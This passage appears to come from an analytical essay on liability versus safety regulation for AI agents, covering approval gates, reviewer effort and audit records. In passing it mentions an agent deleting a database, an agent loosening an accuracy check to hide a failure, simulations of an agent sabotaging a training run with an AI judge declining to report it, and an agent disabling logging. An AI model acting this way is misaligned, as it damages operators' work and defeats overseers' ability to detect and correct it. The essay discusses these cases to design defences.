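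The same mismatch can arise inside a firm. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides how much of a job to hand to an AI system and how carefully to check the result. The worker weighs the effort against what they would personally lose from a failure, which may be much less than the employer would lose. Checking too little can then be rational, even for a worker who isn't tired and doesn't trust the AI too much. The model also predicts that a worker only slightly less skilled at checking may stop checking altogether. A firm could therefore keep an approval gate in its official process after the employees responsible for it have stopped reading the requests.

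Bauer (2026) observes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that outsiders can see whether a firm appointed and trained a reviewer, but not whether that person could catch a mistake. In Bauer's model, a provider can prove that its oversight works only by promising to pay when the oversight fails. If each failure caused a $100,000 loss and the client could prove only half of them, the provider would have to promise $200,000 per proven failure to cover the average loss. The provider must also be able to afford the promise, and a court must be willing to enforce it. Bauer expects American courts to enforce only compensation for the actual loss, which would rule out the $200,000 promise.

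Bauer runs a compliance firm and chose the model's values from legal sources and earlier work, so the model's predictions about particular countries are speculative. The basic idea is still useful for reading agent contracts. A developer that advertises effective safeguards but limits its liability to a few months' fees gives customers very little reason to believe the advertisement.

### Whether liability comes too late

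One objection is that liability applies only after the harm. A court order can't stop an agent that deletes a database in nine seconds. DeBardeleben (2026) develops this objection in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, drawing on his work at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In his example, an agent has to rescue a failed physics simulation. Unlike a scientist, the agent has no career to lose, and it could make the program finish by loosening an accuracy check, which would hide the fault that caused the failure.

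DeBardeleben still wants organisations to be liable, but he argues that liability has to take effect before the action, through controls and records. A laboratory that expects to answer for a ruined project can restrict the agent's permissions, test its changes in a sandbox, require independent approval for sensitive steps and make sure it can undo them. In the database example, a firm that expects to pay the full $100,000 has a reason to buy the $0.50 review in advance.

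The approval has to be independent of the agent. DeBardeleben cites simulations by Anthropic in which an agent sabotaged a training run it opposed, and an AI judge that shared the objection declined to report it. The cases were artificial, but they show how a second model can fail in the same way as the first. A developer that replaces human reviewers with an automated check should therefore test that check on the mistakes the agent typically makes.

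The reply also depends on the firm expecting to pay. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four considerations for choosing between liability and safety rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. With approval gates, developers and deployers know much more than a regulator about which actions need review, which favours liability. But a small deployer may be unable to pay for a large loss, and a stranger who loses a place in a queue won't sue. Legal rules that require a gate make more sense in such cases, particularly where an action is irreversible and affects outsiders.

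*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* concludes that using both together is generally better than relying on either alone. Regulators lack perfect information, and liability deters less when the responsible party might not be sued or might be unable to pay. A law could, for instance, require approval before an agent deletes other people's data and leave other decisions to companies, which would have to pay for their mistakes.

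### Records an outsider could check

A court, insurer or customer can't judge whether removing an approval gate was justified from a single success rate. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that developers' published test results counted different things. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, while Anthropic counted each task once after as many as 30 attempts. A reported failure rate of 0% may not mean there were no failures if the developer gives neither the number of trials nor its rounding rule.

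Evidence about reviewers is just as important. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends recording how many requests each reviewer approves per hour, how long they spend on each one, how often they overrule the agent and how many planted errors they catch.

| Record from before the removal | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Versions of the agent, model and automated check, with the tasks and permissions they covered | Whether the evidence applies to the product now in use |
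| Number of trials and of distinct situations, how the company chose them, and what it counted as a failure | Whether the sample supports the claimed failure rate |
| Planted dangerous actions that the person, the check, both or neither stopped | What the gate added |
| Review times and approvals per hour | Whether reviewers had time to read the requests |
| Assumed cost of a review, likely loss, and who would bear it | Whether the company ignored harm to other people |
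| Failure rate at which the company would restore the gate | Whether it later followed its own rule |

The company should complete and date these records before it removes the gate. Otherwise it could choose favourable assumptions after an accident, or a court could treat a reasonable decision as careless because it turned out badly. Some of the material would be confidential, but an insurer or auditor could examine it without publishing it.

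Later records should cover the actions the automated check blocked as well as the harm that occurred. A rise in blocked actions after an update could show that the agent had become more reckless before any of its mistakes got through, but it could also mean the check had become stricter. Running the old and new checks on the same stored actions would help tell which had changed.

The records also need protection from the agent. Taneja and Weber's system signs an entry for every decision, and each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so anyone with the key can detect later changes. They concede that an agent with enough access to the machine could still switch the system off. Copying each entry to a server the agent can't reach would at least preserve the entries made before then.
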